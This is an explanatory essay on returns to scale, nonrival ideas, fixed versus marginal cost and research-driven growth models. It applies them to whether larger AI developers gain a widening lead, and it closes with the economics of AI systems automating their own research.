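# Increasing returns from ideas, fixed costs and experience, and whether larger AI enterprises gain disproportionately

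## What it means for returns to scale to increase

Returns to scale describe how an operation's output changes when all its inputs grow in the same proportion. If doubling the workers, machines and materials exactly doubles output, returns to scale are constant. If output less than doubles, they are decreasing, and if it more than doubles, they are increasing. The concept matters for companies that develop artificial intelligence because they spend billions of dollars a year on computing, and because their main product, a trained model, is a file that they can copy. An AI enterprise with twice the resources of another may or may not produce more than twice as much, and even if it does, it may not widen its lead over its rivals.

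### One input and all inputs

A production function gives the output an enterprise can get from each combination of inputs. In the textbook chapter *Growth and Ideas*, Jones (2007) writes output as A × K^(1/3) × L^(2/3), where K is capital (machines and buildings), L is labour, and A is the stock of ideas (the designs and instructions the enterprise works from).

If labour and ideas stay fixed at one unit each, 8 machines make 2 units of output, 27 make 3, and 64 make 4. Going from 2 units to 3 takes 19 extra machines, and going from 3 to 4 takes 37. Economists call this diminishing returns to one input, and it happens because more machines share the same workers. If the workers double along with the machines, output exactly doubles. Returns to scale in machines and workers are therefore constant, even though each machine added without more workers raises output by less than the one before.

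A firm can have increasing returns to scale even if each input has diminishing returns. In an example from Osborne's online tutorial, *The theory of the firm and industry equilibrium*, output depends on the product of two inputs, each raised to the power 3/4. Doubling either input alone raises output by 68 per cent, while doubling both raises it by 183 per cent. So knowing that a developer doubled its chips and got only 68 per cent more output tells us very little about its returns to scale, unless we also know what happened to staff, power and all its other inputs.

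Scale elasticity is the percentage rise in output from a one per cent rise in all inputs. A value above 1 means increasing returns. For functions of the kind above, the elasticity is the sum of the exponents, which is 1 for Jones's machines and workers and 1.5 for Osborne's pair of inputs. Doubling all inputs then multiplies output by 2 raised to the power of the elasticity. That is 2.83 for an elasticity of 1.5 but only 2.14 for an elasticity of 1.1, so an enterprise can have increasing returns and gain rather little from them. Osborne also points out that returns may increase over one range of output and decrease over another, so an elasticity measured at one size may not hold at ten times that size.

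### Rival inputs and nonrival ideas

If the enterprise in Jones's example doubles its ideas as well as its machines and workers, output quadruples. Ideas appear separately in the formula because, unlike machines, they can be used by any number of users at once. Romer (1990), in *Endogenous Technological Change*, calls such inputs nonrival, and calls an input rival if one user's use of it denies it to others. A factory is rival, but a second factory can work from the same product design as the first. Romer used this difference to prove that production with useful ideas has increasing returns.

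A company cannot directly double its ideas, though. It can only hire researchers and buy computing for experiments, without knowing what they will find. If doubling its research improves its ideas by only 20 per cent, then doubling its other inputs as well raises output 2.4 times in Jones's function, rather than 4 times. How much research improves ideas is an empirical question, and it accounts for most of the disagreement about the size of the effect.

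Rivalry differs from excludability. A good is excludable if its owner can keep others from using it, by secrecy, law or technical means. Romer (1990), in *Are Nonconvexities Important for Understanding Growth?*, illustrates the difference with everyday examples. A car is rival and easy to keep for oneself. A parking space at a shopping centre is also rival, but hard to reserve. Software is nonrival, yet copy protection or copyright can make it excludable, while basic science is nonrival and open to all. In another of his examples, two former employees of the chemical company Du Pont asked for $10 million to keep quiet about how it made Lycra. Had they revealed the process, Du Pont could still have used it but would have lost exclusive control over it.

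Nonrivalry means only that sharing an idea is feasible. *Paul Romer* (Jones, 2019) notes that patents may restrict an idea's use and that people may forget an idea, as happened with Roman concrete.

Sorted by these definitions, the inputs of an AI enterprise look roughly like this:

| Input | Rival? | Can the owner exclude others? |
|---|---|---|
| Chips, electricity, buildings | Yes | Yes |
| Working time of researchers and engineers | Yes | Yes, while they stay |
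| Model weights (the numbers a model acquires in training) | No | Yes while secret, hardly at all after publication |
| Code and unpublished research findings | No | In part, since staff move and rivals make inferences |
| Published research | No | No |

Computing, the rival part, is expensive. Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, published its accounts in October 2026 ahead of a share listing. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing opens the books* (2026) puts its spending on computing and infrastructure at $8.95 billion for the first half of the year. The costs include cloud fees, data-centre space, equipment leases and energy bills, according to Daily Sabah's *Anthropic's IPO* (2026). In the filing, Anthropic describes its computing capacity as "a single, shared resource across all workloads" (quoted in Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes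 to R&D*, 2026) and adds that customers want more of it than the company has. The capacity is rival because a chip being used for research cannot serve customers at the same time.

Model weights are unusual because they store skills in a file, which a company can copy as often as it likes. In Romer's account, a human skill such as the ability to add is rival because it belongs to one person, who can be in only one place at a time, and training a second person costs as much as training the first. The research organisation Epoch AI calls this property of models "train once, deploy many" and notes that developers commonly train frontier models on tens of thousands of chips, while each running copy needs only a few dozen. Those chips are still rival, however, and the copies can't do any work without them.

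When an enterprise cannot fully exclude others from using its ideas or experience, they get some of the benefit without paying for it. Economists call this a spillover. *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025), an essay from Forethought, a research group that studies the transition to advanced AI, gives the example of OpenAI's o1, a model that reasons at length before it answers. When OpenAI announced o1, it published a graph of performance against the computing spent on each answer. The essay argues that the announcement alone made similar systems much easier for others to build.

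### Fixed cost and marginal cost

The cost of developing an idea is fixed, meaning that it does not depend on how many units the enterprise produces with it. Marginal cost is the cost of producing one more unit. In Jones's example, a new antibiotic costs $800 million to develop and $10 a dose to make. The average cost is $810 a dose for one million doses, $20 for 80 million and $11 for 800 million.

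This is increasing returns, since twice the spending buys more than twice the doses. But the advantage fades as volume grows, because the average cost gets close to $10 and can barely fall further. A better manufacturing method lowers the $10 itself for every dose, however many are made. For an AI developer, the cost of training a particular model is fixed and the cost of computing each answer is marginal. Spreading the training cost over more customers therefore brings a gain that fades as their number grows, while research that makes every answer cheaper or better keeps bringing gains for as long as it succeeds.

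### Three claims about larger enterprises

The statement that a larger enterprise grows disproportionately stronger can mean any of the following:

- Increasing returns: doubling everything the enterprise uses more than doubles its output.
- Faster growth: being larger gives the enterprise a higher percentage growth rate.
- A widening lead: the ratio of its output to that of its rivals rises over time.

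Epoch AI argues that AI has increasing returns to scale. Doubling the computing used to run models doubles the number of copies at work. Doubling the computing used to train them produces better models, so each copy also gets more done. If training computing can substitute for running computing at about one for one, which Epoch AI takes as a rough and quite uncertain central value, doubling both would quadruple output. The estimate sets aside falling prices, and the substitution works only up to a point. Even if the estimate is right, it settles neither of the other claims, as a small example shows.

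Let output equal the square of inputs, which is a scale elasticity of 2. The larger enterprise has 20 units of input and produces 400. The smaller has 10 units and produces 100. Here is what a year might bring:

| During the year | Larger enterprise | Smaller enterprise | Ratio at year's end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both add 10% to their inputs | 484 (+21%) | 121 (+21%) | 4.0 |
| The larger adds 10%, the smaller 15% | 484 (+21%) | 132 (+32%) | 3.7 |
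| Each adds inputs equal to 1% of its output | 576 (+44%) | 121 (+21%) | 4.8 |

Every row has the same strong returns to scale. When both enterprises increase their inputs by a tenth, their outputs grow at the same rate and the ratio between them stays at 4 to 1. When the smaller one adds inputs faster, perhaps because investors want a second supplier, it catches up despite its rival's advantage from returns to scale. The larger enterprise grows faster only in the last row, because that row also assumes that each enterprise turns its output into new inputs. The larger one's 400 units of output then become 4 new units of input, a rise of 20 per cent, while the smaller one's 100 units become 1, a rise of 10 per cent.

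The ratio of the two enterprises' sizes is a better measure of the lead than the difference. When both enterprises grow by 21 per cent, the difference rises from 300 to 363, but the ratio stays the same. The difference widens whenever two enterprises of unequal size grow at the same rate, whatever their returns to scale.

A lead can also widen without increasing returns. If output equals inputs, returns are constant, and the two enterprises produce 20 and 10. If the larger one finds it easier to raise money and increases its inputs by 20 per cent over a year, while the smaller increases its inputs by 10 per cent, they end the year producing 24 and 11. The ratio of their outputs has then risen from 2.0 to about 2.2.

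Growth theory has a version of the same distinction. Ideas give increasing returns in all the models that *Growth* (Jones, 1998) reviews, but a larger population raises the long-run growth rate of income per person in some of them and only its level in others.

Faster growth and a widening lead are harder to tell apart, since an enterprise that outgrows its rival increases its lead by definition. But an enterprise can grow faster as it gets larger without widening its lead, if its rivals benefit enough from research other than their own. Forethought starts from two economies with an 8-to-1 gap, which stays the same if both grow at the same steady rate. It then supposes that growth speeds up with size. With illustrative starting rates of 8 per cent a year for the larger economy and 1 per cent for the smaller, its equation gives a gap of 36 to 1 after ten years. But if the smaller economy can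 copy the larger one's discoveries, and copying adds 7 percentage points to its growth in the first year, the gap does not widen that year, even though size helps the larger economy's own research as much as before.

The essay is explicitly speculative and treats copying as the most serious objection to its argument. It tentatively concludes that a leading country could outgrow the rest of the world only with a concerted effort to stop its technology from spreading. It rates the same outcome for a single company as unlikely but plausible, partly because a company could keep its knowledge to itself more easily than a country could.

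Some of the confusion comes from using one term for two things. In production, "increasing returns" describes how output responds to inputs. *Increasing Returns and the New World of Business* (Arthur, 1996) instead defines it as "the tendency for that which is ahead to get farther ahead". The article gives three reasons to expect this in high technology: up-front costs are high (the first disk of Windows cost Microsoft $50 million and each later disk $3), customers want products compatible with what other people use, and they dislike retraining. Only the first reason concerns how output responds to inputs. The other two concern demand, and could lock in a market for a company even if its returns to scale were constant. Alfred Marshall had already speculated in 1890, according to the Santa Fe Institute's *Increasing Returns*, that if several firms all had increasing returns, the market would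 go to "whatever firm first gets a good start".

### Evidence for each claim

Evidence on increasing returns comes from studying production itself. Theory can show that the scale elasticity exceeds 1 under stated premises, but not by how much. Cost accounts separate fixed from marginal cost, but because they record money, a change in chip prices can look like a change in efficiency. Production records show unit costs falling as output accumulates, partly because of experience and only partly because of size. Experiments that give some researchers more computing or better tools provide the clearest evidence of cause and effect, though they usually vary only one input and so measure returns to that input rather than returns to scale.

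Testing for faster growth requires records of research effort and progress over time. Long historical series exist for fields such as computer chips and farming. For AI the series are short, so researchers fill the gaps with calibrated models, whose results depend on the assumed rate at which ideas get harder to find.

Finding out whether a lead is widening requires tracking several companies over several years, but it is hard to tell why a gap changed. A company may pull ahead through better management, luck or a generous investor even if returns are constant throughout. A gap may also stay the same for years despite strong increasing returns if rivals copy quickly enough.

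## The argument from theory: nonrival ideas

In *Endogenous Technological Change*, Romer proves, without using data, that production with useful ideas has increasing returns. The proof begins with a manufacturer who wants to double output.

### Copying a factory

A manufacturer should be able to double its output by building a second factory with the same kinds of machines and materials and equally skilled workers. Economists call this the replication argument, and it is the usual reason for assuming constant returns to scale. Romer pointed out that the second factory needs its own machines and workers but can use the first one's design.

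Let F(A, X) be the output that a firm gets from its stock of ideas, A, and its rival inputs, X. If the firm multiplies its rival inputs by some factor k greater than 1 and leaves its ideas alone, it gets k times the output:

F(A, kX) = k × F(A, X)

If better ideas also raise output, a firm that multiplies its ideas by k as well must get more than that:

F(kA, kX) > k × F(A, X)

So returns to the rival inputs alone are constant, while returns to rival inputs and ideas together are increasing.

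The argument works only if X includes every rival input, however scarce. Jones imagines an antibiotic that needs very rare ingredients and that only the most expert chemists can assemble. Both the ingredients and the chemists belong in X. The limited supply of chemists may prevent a manufacturer from hiring a second team, but two teams would still make twice as much as one. Romer ignores the fact that factories come in whole numbers, so that a small market might need more than one factory but fewer than two. He does so because this hardly matters for the national economies he is writing about, but it could matter for a single company.

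His example is a maker of computer disk drives:

| | Design time | Factories and workers | Drives a year | Capacity per drive | Total storage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | 10,000 hours | One $10 million factory, 100 workers | 100,000 | 20 megabytes | 2 million megabytes |
| Rival inputs doubled | 10,000 hours | Two factories, 200 workers | 200,000 | 20 megabytes | 4 million megabytes |
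| All inputs doubled | 20,000 hours | Two factories, 200 workers | 200,000 | 30 megabytes | 6 million megabytes |

Doubling all the inputs triples the output, so the scale elasticity is about 1.58 (2^1.58 ≈ 3). Romer gives the starting total as 2 trillion megabytes; it should be 2 million, but the error does not affect the ratios.

The figures are invented, and the proof does not depend on them. If the extra 10,000 hours had led to a drive of only 21 megabytes, the firm would still have more than doubled its total, to 4.2 million megabytes.

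### When better designs take far more effort

Even in Romer's example, doubling the engineering time raises a drive's capacity by only 50%. The table below shows what happens if doubling the time raises capacity by less than that, assuming the same proportional relation between time and capacity at every size.

| Engineering time needed to double a drive's capacity | Capacity gained from twice the time | Output after doubling every input | Scale elasticity |
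|---|---|---|---|
| 2 times as much | 100% | 4.00 times | 2.00 |
| 3.3 times (Romer's example) | 50% | 3.00 times | 1.58 |
| 10 times | 23% | 2.46 times | 1.30 |
| 100 times | 11% | 2.22 times | 1.15 |
| 1,000 times | 7% | 2.14 times | 1.10 |

Returns are increasing in every row, because any improvement at all is enough to make them so. But if doubling a drive's capacity takes a thousand times the engineering, a firm with twice its rival's resources gets only 7 per cent more from each unit of resources.

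A less productive second factory can cancel out an advantage that small. If the second factory produces only 80 per cent as much as the first, because the first has the better site and managers, doubling the factories and workers multiplies output by 1.8. With Romer's improved drive, total output is still 2.7 times the original. With a drive that is only 7 per cent better, it is 1.93 times, so the firm in effect has decreasing returns. By Romer's definition, this firm has not doubled its inputs, because good sites and good managers belong in X. The theorem therefore still holds, but a firm that cannot find more good sites or managers can still face decreasing returns in practice.

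The replication argument also doesn't apply to research. A second factory doubles the output of drives, but a second team of engineers that repeats the first team's work arrives at the same design, and the firm gains nothing. To get more ideas, the firm has to give the second team different work, and the theory doesn't specify how much that will improve the design.

### Why price-taking competition fails

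In the standard model of perfect competition, firms are price takers, meaning they have no influence over the market price, and competition drives that price down to marginal cost. Romer's second result is that a firm with costly ideas cannot survive in such a market.

To see why, suppose the disk-drive maker's factory costs $1 million a year in interest and its 100 workers earn $40,000 each. The firm then spends $5 million a year to make 100,000 drives, or $50 a drive, and with a second factory it could make another 100,000 at the same cost. If drives sell for $50, all the revenue goes to lenders and workers. Nothing is left to pay for the design, which cost $500,000 if engineers cost $50 an hour. A price of $52 would bring in an extra $200,000 a year and repay the design in two and a half years, ignoring interest. But the firm cannot keep the price at $52 if others are free to make the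 same drive for $50. In *Increasing Returns and New Developments in the Theory of Growth*, Romer (1989) makes the general point that a firm that prices at marginal cost cannot recover its research spending, because that spending is not part of the marginal cost of the resulting goods.

The result also follows from what each input earns. The marginal product of an input is the extra output from one more unit of it, and under perfect competition each input earns exactly that. When returns to the rival inputs are constant, these payments add up to the whole of output, by a result known as Euler's theorem. Any payment for ideas then has to come on top:

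F(A, X) < A × (marginal product of A) + X × (marginal product of X)

In the textbook function A × K^(1/3) × L^(2/3), for instance, paying inputs their marginal products gives one third of output to machines (K) and two thirds to workers (L). Paying for ideas (A) the same way would take an amount equal to the entire output again, so the firm would owe twice what it produces.

Economists had known about this difficulty for decades, and most growth models avoided it. In Robert Solow's 1956 model, technology improves without anyone paying for it. Karl Shell, in the 1960s, had the government provide it, and Kenneth Arrow had it arise as a by-product of investment. None of these models includes a company that pays for research because it expects to profit. Romer wanted to keep three premises: that improvements in technology drive growth, that people pursue them largely for gain, and that a design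 is nonrival. He concluded that all three can hold only if firms have some market power, meaning they can charge more than marginal cost. He credits Joseph Schumpeter with suggesting this in 1942. Shell had also used the replication argument in 1973 to show that perfect competition leaves nothing to pay for innovation, though Jones finds the growth models in that paper unsatisfying and not fully worked out.

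Price-taking competition can fail without one company ending up with the whole market. In Romer's model, many firms have this kind of market power, each selling its own design at a price above the cost of production. Anyone can enter with a new design, and entry continues until the profits from a design just repay the cost of creating it. Shell's paper had a single monopolist instead, and Romer objects that a model dominated by one firm is hard to apply to a whole economy.

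The Growth Economics Blog's *Embedded Ideas and Economic Growth* (2015) reduces the problem to three conditions, of which only two can hold together:

- Returns to scale in rival inputs are constant.
- Nonrival ideas earn some part of output.
- Rival inputs earn their full marginal product.

Romer's theory drops the assumption that workers and owners of machines earn their full marginal product. They earn somewhat less, and the difference pays for the ideas.

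### Boldrin and Levine's objection

Boldrin and Levine (2002), in *Perfectly Competitive Innovation*, argue that innovation does not need market power. In their view, an idea has economic value only when embodied in a particular copy, such as a book, a machine or a person who understands it, and every copy is rival. Even software takes up computer memory and somebody's time to install, and only one person can use a given copy at a time.

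In Boldrin and Levine's model, an inventor makes the first copy of a new product and sells it without a patent. Whoever owns a copy can either use it or spend time making more copies from it, up to a fixed maximum. Buyers will therefore pay as much for the first copy as they expect all later copies to be worth, and the inventor goes ahead if that price covers the cost of inventing. Because only one copy exists at the start and buyers are impatient, the price of the first copy never falls to zero, however fast copying becomes. Faster copying can raise that price if demand is elastic, meaning that sales rise more than proportionally when the product's price falls. Boldrin and Levine conclude that "even a minuscule amount of rivalry can turn standard results upside down". The model has constant returns to scale, since two copies produce twice as many further copies as one.

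They admit that every invention has some minimum cost, because half an invention is useless, and that the price of the first copy may not cover it. They say they have no adequate theory of competition for such cases.

*Was Napster Right?* (Clement 2002), an article for the Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis, collected reactions from other economists. Romer agreed that somebody has to write a formula down before anyone can use it, but he thought the cost of the paper was so trivial in a large market that economists could reasonably ignore it. He also called the inventor's right to sell the first copies "an empty promise". If a drug company cannot restrict what buyers do with its first pills, he argued, a generic drug maker can buy one, analyse it and start production, so nobody will pay millions for a pill. Benjamin Klein of the University of California, Los Angeles, objected to the assumption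 of elastic demand. He argued that if it held for music, record companies would already be pricing CDs as low as possible.

The Growth Economics Blog replies differently, arguing that Boldrin and Levine confuse rivalry with excludability. Someone who learns to solve differential equations takes nothing away from the people who could already solve them, so the skill isn't rival. Those who have it can earn money from it because it is hard to acquire. One reader answered that if each person has to put in the same years of practice, the practice is the real input, and practice is rival. He compared this to two farmers who can both have apples if they both do the work of growing them.

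Romer's replication argument works even if copying a design takes some work, as long as it takes little compared with creating the design. Suppose that his disk-drive design takes 10,000 hours of engineering to create and another 100 to move to a second factory. The firm can then double its factories with only 1% more design work, so returns are still strongly increasing. If the move took another 10,000 hours, the firm would have to double its design work to open the second factory, and returns would be constant. Boldrin and Levine accept that copying is usually much easier than creation, since they describe reproduction as having a low and practically constant marginal cost.

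They have a stronger case that innovation doesn't require a monopoly. Fashion designers copy each other freely and still produce new designs every year. Robert Lucas of the University of Chicago told Clement that the theory was correct but that the question was where it applied. He thought it applied to music, which people would keep writing without copyright, but doubted that it applied to medicines, which cost millions to develop. The Growth Economics Blog sides with Romer on rivalry but also argues that he overstated the need for monopoly. If an idea is hard to copy, its owner can make money from it even while competing with the few others who have copied it. An industry can therefore have increasing returns and still support several competing firms.

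### A trained model as a copyable skill

A design also differs from a human skill, such as the ability to add, in the cost of a second copy, and Romer classed such skills as rival. *Human Capital and Knowledge* describes a skill as a set of connections between neurons in one person's brain. To pass it on, that person has to put it into words and someone else has to learn it, and both steps are slow and expensive. The people who built early expert systems, programs meant to capture what a specialist knows, found that getting the knowledge out of the specialist was much harder than they had expected. Romer notes that computer code can avoid the second step, because it can create value by running on a machine without anyone having to learn what is in it.

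A trained AI model does the same for skills that nobody has managed to write down as rules. Such a skill used to be part of X, the rival inputs, because it was tied to the people who had it. It is now part of A, the nonrival ideas, because the developer can copy the model.

The memory and machinery that Boldrin and Levine insist on are real costs, but Romer's formula already includes them, because the chips that each running copy occupies are still part of X. The source of scarcity is also different. In Boldrin and Levine's model, output is limited at first because few copies exist, whereas an AI developer can make as many copies of the file as it likes but runs short of chips to run them on.

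Epoch AI's *Train Once, Deploy Many* derives a formula for the size of the effect. Let T be the computing that a developer spends on training a model and I the computing it spends on running it. The derivation needs two assumptions:

- With the same model, twice the running computing gives twice the output.
- Developers can trade training for running. A model trained with one tenth of the computing can match the original if it gets 10^c times as much computing when it runs, for instance to reason at greater length or to generate several answers and keep the best.

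Together these make output proportional to I × T^c. If a developer doubles both kinds of computing, its output rises by a factor of 2^(1 + c), so the scale elasticity is 1 + c.

Romer's disk-drive example fits the same formula, with factories and workers in place of I, engineering hours in place of T, and c equal to about 0.58. Epoch AI's central case, one-for-one substitution, implies a c of 1 and an elasticity of 2. If c were actually 0.1, the elasticity would be 1.1, as in the last row of the table on design effort. The conclusion that AI has strong increasing returns therefore depends heavily on c.

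In practice, developers can often trade computing used to train a model for computing used to run it only over a range of a few factors of ten. Epoch AI argues that this limit doesn't matter much, because a developer that doubles both kinds of computing keeps the ratio between them the same, so the formula only has to hold for ratios within some fixed band. But Epoch AI expects increasing returns to stop after some number of doublings. Language models produce text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and producing an original token takes at least about one arithmetic operation. If returns increased forever, the computing needed per token would eventually fall below that minimum.

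The formula covers only a developer's gains from using more computing with its existing methods. Finding better methods is the kind of research in Romer's example, and any gains from it are additional. Epoch AI argues that the case for increasing returns is therefore stronger for AI than for human economies, which gain from new ideas but cannot copy a trained worker.

### Who gets the gain

Whether a larger firm gains an advantage over its rivals depends on how far it can keep them from using its ideas. In *Nonrival Goods After 25 Years*, Romer attributes that ability to a choice about rules, such as how much protection patents give.

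A hypothetical disk-drive maker has two factories, 200 workers and 20,000 hours of design time, and a smaller rival has half of each. If the larger firm keeps its 30-megabyte design to itself, it produces 6 million megabytes of storage a year and the smaller firm produces 2 million, a ratio of 3 to 1. If the smaller firm obtains the design, it produces 3 million, and the ratio falls to 2 to 1, the same as the ratio of their factories. The technology is the same in both cases, and the industry produces more when the design spreads. But the larger firm loses its disproportionate advantage, even though it alone developed the better design. The smaller firm could also save its own 10,000 hours of design work from then on.

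Alfred Marshall needed to explain why an industry with increasing returns still had many firms in it. One of his answers was that firms, like trees, grow tall and then die, an analogy Romer calls famous but unpersuasive. His other answer, which lasted much longer, was that firms benefit from the growth of the whole industry, so returns can increase for the industry even when no single firm gains from its own size. Frank Knight objected in the 1920s that nobody had named a convincing case of this. Romer thinks the best candidate was knowledge of a trade that nobody can keep secret, which Marshall himself had suggested.

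Most technology falls between a perfect secret and common knowledge. In a 1979 paper, Zvi Griliches split the results of a firm's research into a part the firm can keep to itself and a part that benefits everyone. He treated the private part like any other input, so a firm had to double it along with its machines to double its output. Romer objects that the private part is nonrival too. The firm can use its own secrets in a second factory without discovering them again, so it has increasing returns from whatever it keeps private. Citing a result by Partha Dasgupta and Joseph Stiglitz, he adds that even partial secrecy rules out an industry of many price-taking firms.

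In Romer's own model, an inventor captures only part of the gain from a new idea. As Jones describes it, a patent gives the inventor the exclusive right to produce with the new design, but later researchers benefit from the insight behind it. An AI developer that keeps its model weights secret but publishes some of its research is in a similar position. Only the developer earns money from running the model, but its findings make its rivals' research easier.

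But copying doesn't always erase a lead. Boldrin and Levine cite a study of financial securities by Enrique Schroth and Helios Herrera, in which competitors copied new products extremely quickly and without legal obstacles. The innovators still kept a dominant share of the market because developing the products had given them greater expertise. Boldrin and Levine also argue that a monopolist with exclusive rights over every later use of its invention may innovate less than competing firms would.

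An innovator can also lose its position without anybody copying it. In the growth models that followed Philippe Aghion and Peter Howitt's 1992 work, a firm that introduces a better or cheaper substitute for an existing product takes over the profits of the firm that sold the old one. A company with twice the resources and strongly increasing returns then keeps its advantage only until somebody else, possibly a newcomer, develops a better design.

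## Models of research: from higher output to faster growth

Romer's theorem does not specify how much research it takes to improve ideas. Growth models add a second equation for this, which gives the growth rate of the stock of ideas, A, for any amount of research effort, R. Research effort combines researchers, computing for experiments and all other inputs to finding ideas. Economists have argued about the form of this equation since the 1990s, because it determines whether doubling research speeds up progress permanently or only temporarily.

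### Romer's growth equation

In Romer's 1990 model, the growth rate of ideas is proportional to research effort:

growth rate of A = θ × R

Here θ is a constant that measures how productive researchers are. If 100 researchers increase the stock of ideas by 2 per cent a year, 200 researchers increase it by 4 per cent a year, however large the stock already is. Because the stock keeps growing, each researcher has to add more to it every year to maintain the same percentage growth. Romer justified this with a spillover, in which every discovery makes later researchers more productive.

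A subsidy that permanently moves people into research then permanently raises the economy's growth rate. If two companies each relied only on their own ideas, the equation would mean that the one with twice the research effort grows twice as fast forever. If the smaller company's stock of ideas grows by 10 per cent a year and the larger one's by 20 per cent, the larger one has 2.4 times as many ideas after ten years and 78 times as many after fifty.

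### Jones's objection

Jones (1995), in *R&D-Based Models of Economic Growth*, argued that the history of industrialised economies contradicts this prediction. The number of scientists and engineers doing research in the United States had grown more than fivefold since the early 1950s. By Romer's equation, the growth rate should have risen about fivefold too, but it had not risen at all. Population growth explains only part of the increase in researchers, since the share of American workers doing research tripled between 1950 and 1993, according to Jones (2002).

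In a 2019 review of Romer's work, Jones added a theoretical objection. If a fixed number of researchers can make ideas grow exponentially, income per person keeps growing even if ideas are rival, like machines. The growth then follows from the assumed equation for research, and nonrivalry, which Romer considered his main discovery, is not essential to it.

Economists have explained the missing acceleration in two ways. Jones argues that ideas get harder to find. Young (1995), in *Growth Without Scale Effects*, suggested instead that a larger market leads to more varieties of each product, such as more types of contraceptive, and that each variety needs its own research. If the amount of research and the number of varieties both double, each variety improves no faster than before. Similarly, an AI developer that used all its extra researchers to maintain a longer list of products would not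 improve each product any faster.

### When ideas get harder to find

A more general equation covers both Romer's case and Jones's:

growth rate of A = R^λ × A^(−β)

The constant θ drops out if we choose suitable units. The duplication exponent, λ, determines how much faster discovery becomes when research effort rises. Doubling effort doubles the rate of discovery if λ is 1, but raises it by only 41 per cent if λ is 0.5, perhaps because some researchers repeat each other's work. The difficulty exponent, β, determines how much harder progress becomes as ideas accumulate. If β is 1, the same research effort yields half the percentage growth once the stock of ideas has doubled.

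In Romer's equation, λ is 1 and β is 0. Jones makes β positive, and the measured values he cites range from about 1/4 for computer chips to about 3 for the whole economy.

"Harder to find" refers to percentage improvements. Suppose β is 0.5 and the stock of ideas quadruples. The same researchers then achieve half the percentage growth, but on a stock four times as large, so they add twice as many ideas each year as before. Earlier papers, including Jones's own, often describe the same relation with an exponent φ, equal to 1 − β, which measures how the absolute number of new ideas depends on the existing stock.

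An example with two laboratories shows how a positive β affects the advantage of size. Each starts with 100 units of ideas and uses only its own discoveries. The smaller does enough research to improve its ideas by 10 per cent in the first year, and the larger does twice as much. If λ and β are both 1, a given amount of research adds the same number of units every year, so the smaller laboratory adds 10 units a year and the larger adds 20.

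| After | Smaller laboratory (growth in the next year) | Larger laboratory (growth in the next year) | Ratio | Ratio under Romer's equation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 years | 100 (10%) | 100 (20%) | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| 10 years | 200 (5.0%) | 300 (6.7%) | 1.5 | 2.4 |
| 50 years | 600 (1.7%) | 1,100 (1.8%) | 1.8 | 78 |
| 100 years | 1,100 (0.9%) | 2,100 (1.0%) | 1.9 | about 6,000 |

The larger laboratory grows twice as fast at first, but after fifty years the two growth rates are nearly equal. The ratio of its ideas to the smaller laboratory's keeps rising towards 2, but ever more slowly.

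Growth slows down in both laboratories because neither increases its research. For growth to stay constant, R^λ has to rise as fast as A^β. In the long run, therefore:

growth rate of A = (λ / β) × growth rate of R

Income per person in the United States has grown by a fairly steady 2 per cent a year for about 150 years. Jones explains this by exponential growth in research effort, which has offset the rising difficulty of finding new ideas. Since the number of researchers cannot grow faster than the population forever, long-run growth in his model depends on population growth. Nonrivalry is again essential, because everyone in a growing population can use the same idea, while machines have to be divided among them.

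### What doubling everything does

The same equation gives the returns to scale. Suppose that an enterprise's research effort grows at a steady rate, so that the growth rate of its ideas settles at some constant g. Then:

g = R^λ × A^(−β), so A^β = R^λ / g, and A is proportional to R^(λ/β)

The ratio λ/β is the return to research, r. An enterprise with twice the research effort of another, growing at the same rate, ends up with 2^r times the ideas.

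Suppose output is the stock of ideas multiplied by the rival inputs used in production. If an enterprise doubles both those inputs and its research effort, the extra machines and workers double its output, and the larger stock of ideas eventually multiplies it by another 2^r. Output therefore rises by a factor of 2^(1 + r), which is a scale elasticity of 1 + r.

If r is 1, doubling everything multiplies output by four. If r is 0.3, it multiplies output by 2.46, the same as for the disk-drive maker that needed ten times the engineering to double a drive's capacity. If output isn't proportional to ideas, and doubling A instead multiplies output by 2^σ, the elasticity is 1 + σr.

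However large β is, r stays above zero, so returns to scale are still increasing. If r is 0.3 and λ is 1, β is 3.3, and each doubling of the stock of ideas cuts research productivity (the growth per unit of research effort) by 90 per cent. Even so, an enterprise that doubles everything gets almost two and a half times the output. Evidence that ideas are getting harder to find can therefore show that returns to scale are increasing only slightly, but not that they are constant or decreasing.

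A single doubling of research doesn't raise growth permanently, either. The growth rate of ideas jumps by a factor of 2^λ and then falls back to where it was, leaving the enterprise with more ideas than it would otherwise have had. The faster the field is moving, the sooner this happens. With λ and β both equal to 1, and ideas growing by 4 per cent a year before the doubling, half of the eventual gain arrives within about 17 years. If ideas triple every year, the pace *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) uses for AI algorithms, half of it arrives in under eight months. So an AI developer may get most of the benefit of a larger research budget while its lead in resources lasts.

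All this assumes that β is constant, but Jones sees no obvious reason why it should be. He compares research to a diamond mine, where rich veins can alternate with poor ones and the total supply is finite. Ideas could get easier to find for years and then run out.

### When AI does the research

In the calculations so far, research effort comes from outside the equation. An enterprise hires people and buys chips, and its discoveries don't change how many researchers it has. But suppose that AI systems do all the research, on a fixed number of chips. A better algorithm lets the same chips run more AI researchers, or faster ones, so research effort rises with the stock of ideas. In the simplest version, R is proportional to A, and the equation becomes:

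growth rate of A = A^λ × A^(−β) = A^(λ − β)

The outcome depends on whether λ is larger than β, or in other words on whether r is above 1.

- If r is below 1, each improvement makes further progress harder by more than it adds to research effort, and growth fades.
- If r is exactly 1, the two effects cancel out and growth is steady.
- If r is above 1, growth gets faster and faster with no additional chips or people. This is self-sustaining acceleration.

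The table below shows how long each doubling of the stock of ideas takes if λ is 1 and the first doubling takes a year.

| β | r | First doubling | Second | Third | Fourth |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.5 | 12 months | 24 months | 48 months | 96 months |
| 1 | 1 | 12 months | 12 months | 12 months | 12 months |
| 0.5 | 2 | 12 months | 8.5 months | 6 months | 4.2 months |

In the last row, the doubling times shrink so quickly that infinitely many doublings would take only about 41 months. Economists call this a singularity, though no real process could follow the equation that far. According to Forethought's *Once AI Research is Automated, Will AI Progress Accelerate?* (2025), r must eventually drop below 1 as a technology approaches physical limits, so any acceleration is one part of an S-shaped curve.

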